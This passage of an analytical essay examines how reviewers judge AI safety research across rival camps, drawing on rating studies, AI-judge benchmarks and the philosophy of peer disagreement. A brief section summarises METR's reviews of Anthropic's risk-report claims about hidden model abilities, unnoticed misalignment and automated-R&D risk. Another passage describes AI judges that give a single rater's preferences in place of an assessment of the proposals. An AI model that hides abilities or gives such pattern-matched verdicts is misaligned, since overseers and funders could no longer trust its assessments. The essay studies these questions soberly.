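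The 53% may be too pessimistic for real applications. One model wrote all the proposals, and nearly three-quarters of the overall scores were 2 or 3. Human applicants probably differ more, and they have track records. But the researchers were also more alike than the wider field. They all came through MATS, a training programme, or Constellation, a research centre, which recruit from overlapping circles. The proposals covered only empirical topics, such as supervising more capable models and building model organisms, so the study can't show how these researchers would rate the mathematics of the applicant in the opening example, or how he would rate their experiments.

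If researchers who share a general approach agree little in their ratings, then a low rating from a rival camp is weak evidence that differing premises caused it, because a second reviewer from the applicant's own camp might also have given a low rating. To show that premises matter, a study would need to compare disagreement between camps with disagreement within them.

Low agreement can also hide real differences. In a separate comparison, the team asked researchers to choose between human-written proposals and proposals from the same AI system. Each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they might have produced this even split even if one kind was clearly better.

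### What the researchers disagreed about

The team recorded the discussions and identified 129 disagreements. Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, summarised them, drew up a list of causes and assigned each disagreement a main cause. This report adds the last column of the table, which sorts the causes by whether they involve premises.

| Main cause | Share | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
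| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AI will behave | 23% | Partly premises |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Partly premises, partly priorities |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Error |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Error |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Fault in the proposal |
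| Unclear how far a proposal answered its question | 5% | Ambiguous task |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The two kinds of error account for 26% of the disagreements. A reviewer can correct such errors by rereading the proposal or looking up the earlier work, without changing her mind about AI.

The first two causes account for 44% of the disagreements, but not all of that is disagreement about premises. Whether future AI systems will hide their goals is a premise, because whole agendas depend on the answer, but whether a particular training method will work on a slightly different task is usually a narrower technical question that an experiment might settle in weeks. Differences in weights also reflect premises only some of the time. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years has a reason to care more about tractability, while someone else may just enjoy new ideas. So premises explain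 at most 44% of the disagreements, unless they also contribute to the other causes.

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may do little to change raters' priorities. In one recorded case, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while her partner marked it down for lacking novelty. Both kept their rankings even though they understood each other's reasons.

These percentages depend on the judgment of an AI model at every stage. Baig and colleagues don't report checking its classifications against a person's. A model can easily spot a misreading that somebody admits to, but it may miss a premise that neither researcher states. Two researchers from the same camp may also share many premises that they never discuss, so a mixed panel would probably have disagreed about premises more often.

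The team recommends that future studies ask researchers to rate proposals only in their own narrow areas. That should reduce errors, especially those caused by not knowing earlier work. But people who specialise in an area also tend to believe in it, so agreement might rise partly because fewer sceptics would be rating the proposals. A funder who followed this advice would get more consistent ratings within each agenda but would still have to compare agendas herself.

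### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

To rate a proposal, a researcher has to predict what the project would achieve. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower task: rating arguments about questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. Such questions include much of philosophy and parts of AI safety. The researchers thought people could judge these arguments more easily than the conclusions, especially when they know what each argument is responding to.

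In one example, three raters scored critiques of an argument that facts alone can imply that somebody ought to do something. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since that premise only reports what she believes, and the raters gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. A reader can see that the second critique is better without deciding whether facts can ever imply an "ought".

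The dataset, known as LMCA, contains many such positions and critiques. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the share that contributes nothing to the argument.
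- Single issue is whether the critique sticks to one point.
- The overall score starts from strength multiplied by centrality, and raters adjust it for insight, errors and poor writing.

A critique's strength times its centrality estimates how much of the position it refutes. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because either of two independent facts, X and Y, would make it true, and each is 50% likely. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall from 75% to 50%, a drop of one-third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. Calculating the probability of Z directly gives the same result, since it falls from 75% to 62.5%, a drop of one-sixth.

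Raters are supposed to imagine that they found the position convincing and had not yet thought of any objections, then estimate how much the critique would lower their confidence. This is a form of conditional assessment, although raters assume the position being critiqued rather than a researcher's worldview.

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version of the dataset, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, so a typical argument still has only one or two ratings. Most of the scores therefore reflect Cooper's judgment, and the evidence on agreement comes mainly from a much smaller test.

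For that test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They first worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the criteria, each person's initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on average, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. The final average includes each person's own rating, which makes agreement look slightly better than it was.

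The raters reduced most of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, but three remained. One was about what a text meant, and another was about how much of a critique the position already accounted for. The third was about a critique that used intuition to argue that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than a person whose legs were removed by their government. Raters gave this critique strengths from 0.30 to 0.83. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people often find an intuition compelling because they already accept the conclusion, or accept the conclusion because of the intuition. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but note that other raters might have produced different results.

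### Why the LMCA and TASTE figures are not comparable

According to Epoch AI, LMCA estimates that a perfect judge's overall scores would have a correlation of about 0.85 with the human average, falling short of 1 because the human ratings are noisy. This figure is not comparable with the 77% from TASTE, so the two don't show whether researchers agree more about arguments than about proposals.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A TASTE percentage is the share of pairs that two sources put in the same order, and guessing gives 50%. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of r would mean the same order for a share of

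1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of randomly chosen pairs, which is about 82% when r is 0.85. But the 77% is for pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the difference was clear. For unselected pairs, they found agreement of about 50%.

That comparison isn't fair either. LMCA contains many nearly worthless critiques and some excellent ones, and a wide range of quality raises a correlation. An average of several people's scores is also less noisy than one person's, so if individual raters correlated at 0.7 with one another, each would correlate at about 0.8 with the average of four others. The LMCA raters were also a small group who wrote or helped to refine the criteria and spent hours discussing 52 short critiques, while the TASTE researchers had an hour for fifteen proposals.

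The two studies are consistent with the idea that arguments are easier to judge than proposals, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it. In a better test, the same people would rate both a set of proposals and the individual arguments in them.

### Whether anyone measured the raters' own views

Neither study reports a systematic measure of what raters believed about the disputed questions. Baig and colleagues recorded scores, confidence and comments, but not beliefs such as how hard each researcher thought alignment was, so they can't tell whether researchers preferred proposals that fitted their own worldview.

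Cooper and colleagues found that their raters largely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This is consistent with people being able to judge an argument without sharing its conclusion, but the finding comes from a single critique, and the raters agreed only after discussing it.

Stanovich and West's argument evaluation test recorded people's own opinions first, a step the LMCA ratings lack. The LMCA team could add it by asking each rater how likely they think each position is before showing them the critiques. They would also need more than one main rater, because a single person's views could affect every score without anyone being able to tell.

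### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a review from October 2026, assessors accepted a conclusion but criticised the argument for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

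Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found the report's case far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

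People prone to the agreement effect would go easy on an argument whose conclusion they accept, and these reviewers did not. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, which if anything gave the reviewers a reason to be gentle, although Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is still limited evidence that assessors can judge an argument separately from its conclusion, because the reviewers were not strongly committed to the conclusion and an independent evaluator has a reputation for strictness to protect. The grantmaker's task is also harder than theirs, because she needs to recognise good work that leads to conclusions she rejects.

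METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more private information. It again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, this time the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR thinks it plausible that the models have already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk. A reader who knew only that METR and Anthropic both considered the risk low would miss this disagreement.

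### AI models as judges of research

Using an AI judge might reduce the influence of human camps on ratings, and models did fairly well on LMCA. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had an average error of 0.21 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.14 for Caspar Oesterheld, another rater. But models still made some crude mistakes. For example, Claude Opus 4 gave an overall score of 0.9 to the critique that wrongly found an "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

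Models did worse on TASTE. Baig and colleagues tested models released up to July 2026, and in the main test Fable 5 chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with the estimated 77% for other researchers. This was only narrowly better than chance, and none of the other eighteen models was clearly better than guessing. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little.

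Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Some models' answers also changed considerably when the team reversed the order of the two proposals.

The team also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important. The answers had correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 with the models' own preferences, but only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Models and researchers may disagree about what matters for AI safety, or the researchers may have given importance little weight. It is hard to tell without a record of the researchers' views.

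In another test, the models saw how researchers had scored and commented on other proposals. This helped some models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which rose from 59% to 66%. Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations for their choices often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. In one explanation, a model noted that a researcher had marked down a project similar to one of the two proposals, and it slightly favoured the other.

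A model that works this way predicts the rater's opinion instead of judging the proposal. If a funder trained it on her own past decisions, it could learn that she dislikes theory and then give theorists low marks for quality. The right answer for each pair in TASTE is one researcher's preference, so a better score wouldn't reveal the problem. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences.

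## Whether competence can be judged without using the disputed premises

A funder who trained an AI judge on her past decisions would pass her premises on to it, and she may find it just as hard to keep them out of her own judgment. The grantmaker thinks her applicant is wrong about how AI will develop, and because that question is so central to his work, she might suspect that he reasons badly in general and mark him down for it. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether this kind of inference is legitimate.

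### The independence principle

The philosopher David Christensen defends an independence principle in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this principle, a person who judges how much someone else's opinion on a question is worth must not rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion on that question. Otherwise, a grantmaker who thinks current models are a good guide to future AI could argue that an applicant has misjudged the evidence because he disagrees. That argument assumes the point in dispute, and a layman could use the same kind of argument to dismiss any number of experts.

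The principle still lets the grantmaker use a lot of evidence. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, distinguishes relying on one's reasoning from citing facts about it. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they are usually equally accurate, each should become much less confident. But if one of them has worked the sum out on paper and checked it several times with a calculator, she can stay fairly confident, even if her friend claims to have done the same. Two people that careful almost never disagree, so something odd has happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, and she knows that she isn't. She could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, so her argument doesn't assume that her answer is correct. Similarly, the grantmaker may count it against the applicant that he hasn't read the main experiments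 on language models, but not that he read them and drew the wrong conclusion.

The same distinction helps with Wentworth's charge that most alignment researchers have settled for an easy substitute for the real problem. Christensen discusses a mathematics test with decoys, which are wrong answers that look right at first. A student rejects an apparent decoy and then learns that her equally able friend chose it. She can stay confident, because people who think they have spotted a decoy are usually right. But if the test also contains correct answers that look like decoys, and her friend was right in half of their past disagreements of this kind, she can no longer dismiss him, even though her mathematical reasoning is the same. The track record justified her confidence in the first case. Wentworth may well have spotted a decoy, but alignment has no answer key, so nobody knows how often people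 in his position are right.

The principle also limits what an assessor may infer about a researcher's ability from his choice of problem. If he doesn't work on the problem she considers crucial, she may not treat it as settled that it is crucial. She may give that premise only the probability it would have without her own reasoning about it.

### The equal weight view

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses how much a person should change her view when someone disagrees with her. He calls the other person her epistemic peer on a question if she thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement about it. On his equal weight view, when they disagree, she should consider her peer's answer as likely to be right as her own.

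Elga argues that denying this leads to an absurdity. Suppose two friends judge many horse races, and neither has any reason to think the other is a worse judge. They disagree on 100 of the races and are never told the results. If one of them is 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagree, she should expect to have been right about 70 of those races. If she also treats the races as independent, she should be more than 99.9% sure that she was right more often than her friend. She would have concluded that she was the better judge just by comparing his answers with hers, and he could use the same method to conclude that he was. If she instead gives each of their verdicts a 50% chance of being right, she learns nothing from the comparison about who is better.

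The figure can differ from 50% when she knows something relevant about the circumstances. If she already thought her friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of their disagreements in hot weather, and the day is hot, she should be 80% confident that he is wrong. Her confidence should match what she would have expected before thinking about the disputed question.

Repeated disagreement can still count against someone without breaking the independence principle, as Christensen shows with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, while the other 1% come from a terrible publisher and are right 1% of the time. A woman is certain she has a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on one true-or-false claim, her confidence in her own almanac's answer should fall from 98% to 60%. If the two contradict each other on three unrelated claims, her confidence in each of her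 almanac's answers should instead be over 99%, because two good almanacs would hardly ever disagree three times in a row and the stranger's is therefore almost certainly bad.

This argument justifies writing off a rival only if the disputed claims are unrelated. Rival alignment researchers disagree about a lot, but ten of their disagreements may all come from one disagreement about whether AI progress will be continuous. The argument also depends on having a reason to trust one's own almanac more from the start. If the woman had given both almanacs the same 1% chance of being bad, three contradictions would leave her with no idea which to believe.

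The equal weight view has its own problem, because able philosophers reject it. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that a supporter who regards the critics as peers should, by her own theory, be only 50% confident in it. The critics also disagree with her about how to respond to that dispute, so her confidence falls to 25%, and so on towards zero. According to Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Elga answered that any such rule has to exempt itself or it becomes incoherent. Weatherson later came to think that his argument works against one motivation for the view, not the view itself. A funder can probably accept this problem, because she can ask reviewers to follow the independence principle to prevent an obvious abuse without being sure that it is the right theory of rational belief.

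### Elga's argument about tangled disputes

If most informed people were peers, the equal weight view would require everyone to give up most of their opinions on politics and philosophy. Elga thinks it doesn't. His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

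1. Ann must treat Beth as a peer on abortion only if, leaving aside her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is as likely as she is to be right.
2. Ann judges this partly by how well Beth has done on connected questions.
3. In Ann's view, Beth has got most of those questions wrong.
4. So Ann does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion.
5. If Ann leaves aside her reasoning about the connected questions too, she gives up so much of her outlook that she has no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability.
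6. So Ann doesn't have to treat Beth as a peer on the whole group of questions either.

Even if Ann admires Beth's mathematics or film criticism, Elga thinks this doesn't help her judge Beth's competence in ethics without relying on the disputed premises, because Ann's view of which abilities make someone good at ethics is part of her own ethical and political outlook.

That last point applies well to alignment, since Wentworth and Aschenbrenner each wanted to recruit from the discipline whose methods he trusted. The disputed premises in alignment are also connected, but more loosely than Ann's and Beth's, and researchers such as Hubinger share some premises with each camp. Elga accepts that people who share much of their outlook may have to treat each other as peers, or nearly so.

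His argument is also about who is likely to be right on the disputed question, and the grantmaker wants to know other things too. She can find out whether the applicant's theorems are correct without any opinion on how reliable he is about the future of AI, for example by asking a mathematician who has never thought about the subject. The argument therefore makes it much harder to judge how well the applicant chooses premises, somewhat harder to judge his choice of problems, and hardly any harder to judge his execution.

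Even where the argument applies, it doesn't give the grantmaker grounds for a low rating. At step 5 Ann has no definite opinion of Beth, not a bad one. Likewise, if the grantmaker sets aside everything in dispute, she can conclude only that she has little evidence about the applicant. If she stops at step 3, she marks him down for disagreeing with her about related questions, and he could do the same to her. Simpson objects that marking people down this way condones dogmatism, because anyone who uses her own opinions to score an opponent's record will find it worse than hers.

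Christensen doubts that Ann would have no grounds left for judging Beth at step 5. She would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He suggests that the less two people agree on, the less evidence each has that the other is reliable, and the less reason each has to change their mind. The extreme case is a man in a tinfoil hat who thinks almost everyone is deluded. He disputes so much that there is hardly any neutral evidence of his reliability, so nobody has to give way to him. There is much more such evidence for a theorist with a record of correct proofs and honest reporting, however strange his views on AI may seem.

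Christensen admits that he has no precise rule for how much reasoning to set aside, but he tentatively suggests setting aside only what the two people dispute. If both friends in the restaurant agree that each owes $42.87 before rounding up to the next dollar, one of them can use that figure when she judges the other's answer of $45. The grantmaker could likewise try to find the exact step at which she and the applicant start to disagree. If they agree about everything current models do and disagree only about what it implies for later systems, she can use his understanding of current models as evidence of his competence.

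### Kelly's case for using the original evidence

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects to the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should split the difference. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2 for some hypothesis, but one says 0.2 and the other says 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far when only one made a mistake. He thinks the original evidence still counts, along with the fact that a peer disagrees, so the reasonable answer lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

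In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but the two peers misread it and say 0.7 and 0.9. They average their answers to 0.8. Kelly objects that, on the equal weight view, 0.8 is then reasonable merely because two people made similar mistakes. Christensen replies that responding correctly to a disagreement doesn't excuse earlier errors, so 0.8 can still be unreasonable. Either way, the example illustrates a risk for a funder whose reviewers all come from one camp, since the reviewers may share a mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

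Kelly thinks people should take their peers' disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. One colleague after another independently examines the proof and wrongly rejects it. She should become less confident, even though the proof is sound. But a sound proof is very strong evidence, and a single colleague's mistake shouldn't cancel it.

Kelly answers Elga's horse-race argument by denying that anyone should adopt a fixed level of confidence, such as 70%. The right level depends on the evidence in each case. Someone who keeps reading the evidence better than her friend may eventually conclude that the friend is worse at it. In Kelly's example, a member of a seminar seems sensible at the first meeting but then spends the semester offering flimsy arguments and weak replies to objections. Whether another member may reasonably think less of him depends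 largely on whether his arguments really are flimsy.

If Kelly is right, the grantmaker may count the applicant's premises against him, provided she has read the evidence about AI correctly. But she may have no way to tell whether she has, since Kelly accepts that misreading the evidence can feel just like reading it correctly. A theorist on the same panel who had misread it would feel equally entitled to mark down experimenters. Kelly may be right about what each of them is justified in believing, but a funder can't turn his view into useful instructions, because reviewers who are wrong would follow them as confidently as reviewers who are right. The Bayesian defence of the agreement effect has the same weakness.

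Kelly also objects that Elga's argument lets the order in which people learn things determine whom they count as peers. Suppose Ann first learns about every moral question on which she and Beth disagree. She decides that Beth isn't a peer and keeps her own opinions. If she had first learned about the many questions on which they agree, she would have accepted Beth as a peer, and by Elga's argument she could not have demoted Beth later because of their disagreements. Order may well affect reviewers in the same way, so the grantmaker might do better to read the applicant's proofs before his views on AI.

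### Judges with different theories of interpretation

Legal scholars have a similar dispute. Textualist judges follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, while intentionalists ask what the legislature meant to communicate. *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law* (Houghton, 2025) discusses William Baude and Ryan Doerfler's argument that judges should give far more weight to colleagues who share their method ("friends") than to those who don't ("foes"). A judge learns from a friend's disagreement that her own method might lead to a different result, but she learns almost nothing from a foe's, because she expected it.

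By this argument, a theorist shouldn't worry much about an experimenter's low opinion of his work, but he should worry if other theorists share it. The argument also makes disagreement within a camp more troubling. The low agreement among the TASTE researchers, for example, should have lowered their confidence in their own ratings.

Houghton thinks Baude and Doerfler define peers too narrowly. In his view, peers must be similarly rational, have access to the same evidence and draw conclusions from it in broadly similar ways, but they don't have to agree about which evidence matters most. Otherwise a physicist who favours general relativity and one who favours quantum mechanics could not be peers. He considers most judges, lawyers and legal academics to be peers, and thinks they should become less confident when they disagree and suspend judgment when opinion is about evenly divided.

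The alignment camps meet most of Houghton's conditions, since they can read the same papers and test the same models. But his physicists each accept the other's evidence as evidence. Altair thinks current models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, which comes close to denying that experiments on them are evidence about it. On that question, Baude and Doerfler's view seems more realistic. Their view also allows foes to respect each other, because a textualist who thinks a legislature's records are irrelevant can still see that a colleague has searched them thoroughly.

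### Evidence both sides could accept

A grantmaker who follows the independence principle needs evidence of a researcher's ability that doesn't depend on her own side of the dispute. Several kinds exist, though a determined critic could find some partisanship in each.

Checked proofs are the most neutral evidence of competence, and they test almost only execution. When a reviewer finds a gap and the author agrees, both have the same reason to trust the reviewer on that point, whatever they think about AI. This happened with MIRI's "Asymptotic Convergence" paper. An experimenter could still complain that a funder who counts theorems favours people who prove them. A correct proof is also very little evidence that the theorem was worth proving.

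Replication is also mainly evidence about execution. If an independent team repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a similar rise in its misalignment score, a theorist would have to accept that the original team had measured something real. She could still deny that the measurement reveals anything about more capable systems, and add that other experimenters decide which results to replicate, so a long list of replications partly shows what is popular among them. For the same reason, replication is only weak evidence of good problem choice.

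Forecasts on undisputed questions reveal more about judgment. For example, both sides could see how Soares's predictions about the 2016 reviews turned out. If a researcher predicts which of his own projects will produce results, his accuracy is evidence of how well he chooses problems. Forecasts about AI progress are also evidence of how well he chooses premises, but only if people who are good at predicting the next two years are also good at predicting superintelligence. Researchers disagree about that, so this evidence has the same weakness as Ann's high opinion of Beth's film criticism. The choice of questions can also favour one side, and Yudkowsky and Christiano searched for a long time before settling on the Olympiad forecast. Kelly notes that track records are much easier to obtain for weather forecasting than for metaphysics, and much of the dispute about superintelligence is closer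 to metaphysics in this respect.

The way a researcher corrects her own errors can be evidence of her competence. Repairing a faulty proof shows good execution, and dropping a failing project shows something about problem choice. Giving up a belief because of new evidence shows how she chooses premises, and an assessor can see this without deciding whether the new belief is true. But assessors may praise only the changes they like. People who had already lost hope in ambitious reverse-engineering see the change of course by Nanda's team as honest correction, while people who hadn't see it as a loss of nerve. Ngo's move towards agent foundations could divide assessors in the same way. It is fairer to ignore the direction of the change and check whether the researcher had said beforehand what would change her mind, and whether that is what happened.

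In the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, a person answers questions as if she held her opponents' view, and judges who do hold it try to tell her answers from those of real supporters. A theorist could write the case for experiments on current models, several experimenters could write their own, and other experimenters could try to pick out the theorist's. If they did no better than chance, the theorist would at least not be rejecting their view out of ignorance.

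The test therefore helps assess a researcher's choice of premises, and also the execution of anyone who criticises other people's research, as Soares did. It doesn't assess proofs or experiments, and a gifted mimic could pass it while rejecting the view for bad reasons. The judges can also be partisan, because they support the view. If they know who wrote what, they can always say that a critic has missed the point. MIRI would have had that power if its approval had decided whether Dewey's summary of its agenda was good enough. Hiding the names removes most of this danger, but theorists disagree about what the core problems are, so whether an outsider passes might depend on which theorist is judging.

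The grantmaker could take the test herself before she rates the applicant. If theorists can easily tell her version of his case from his own, she probably doesn't understand his premises well enough to grant them, and her conditional assessment of his work will be of little use.
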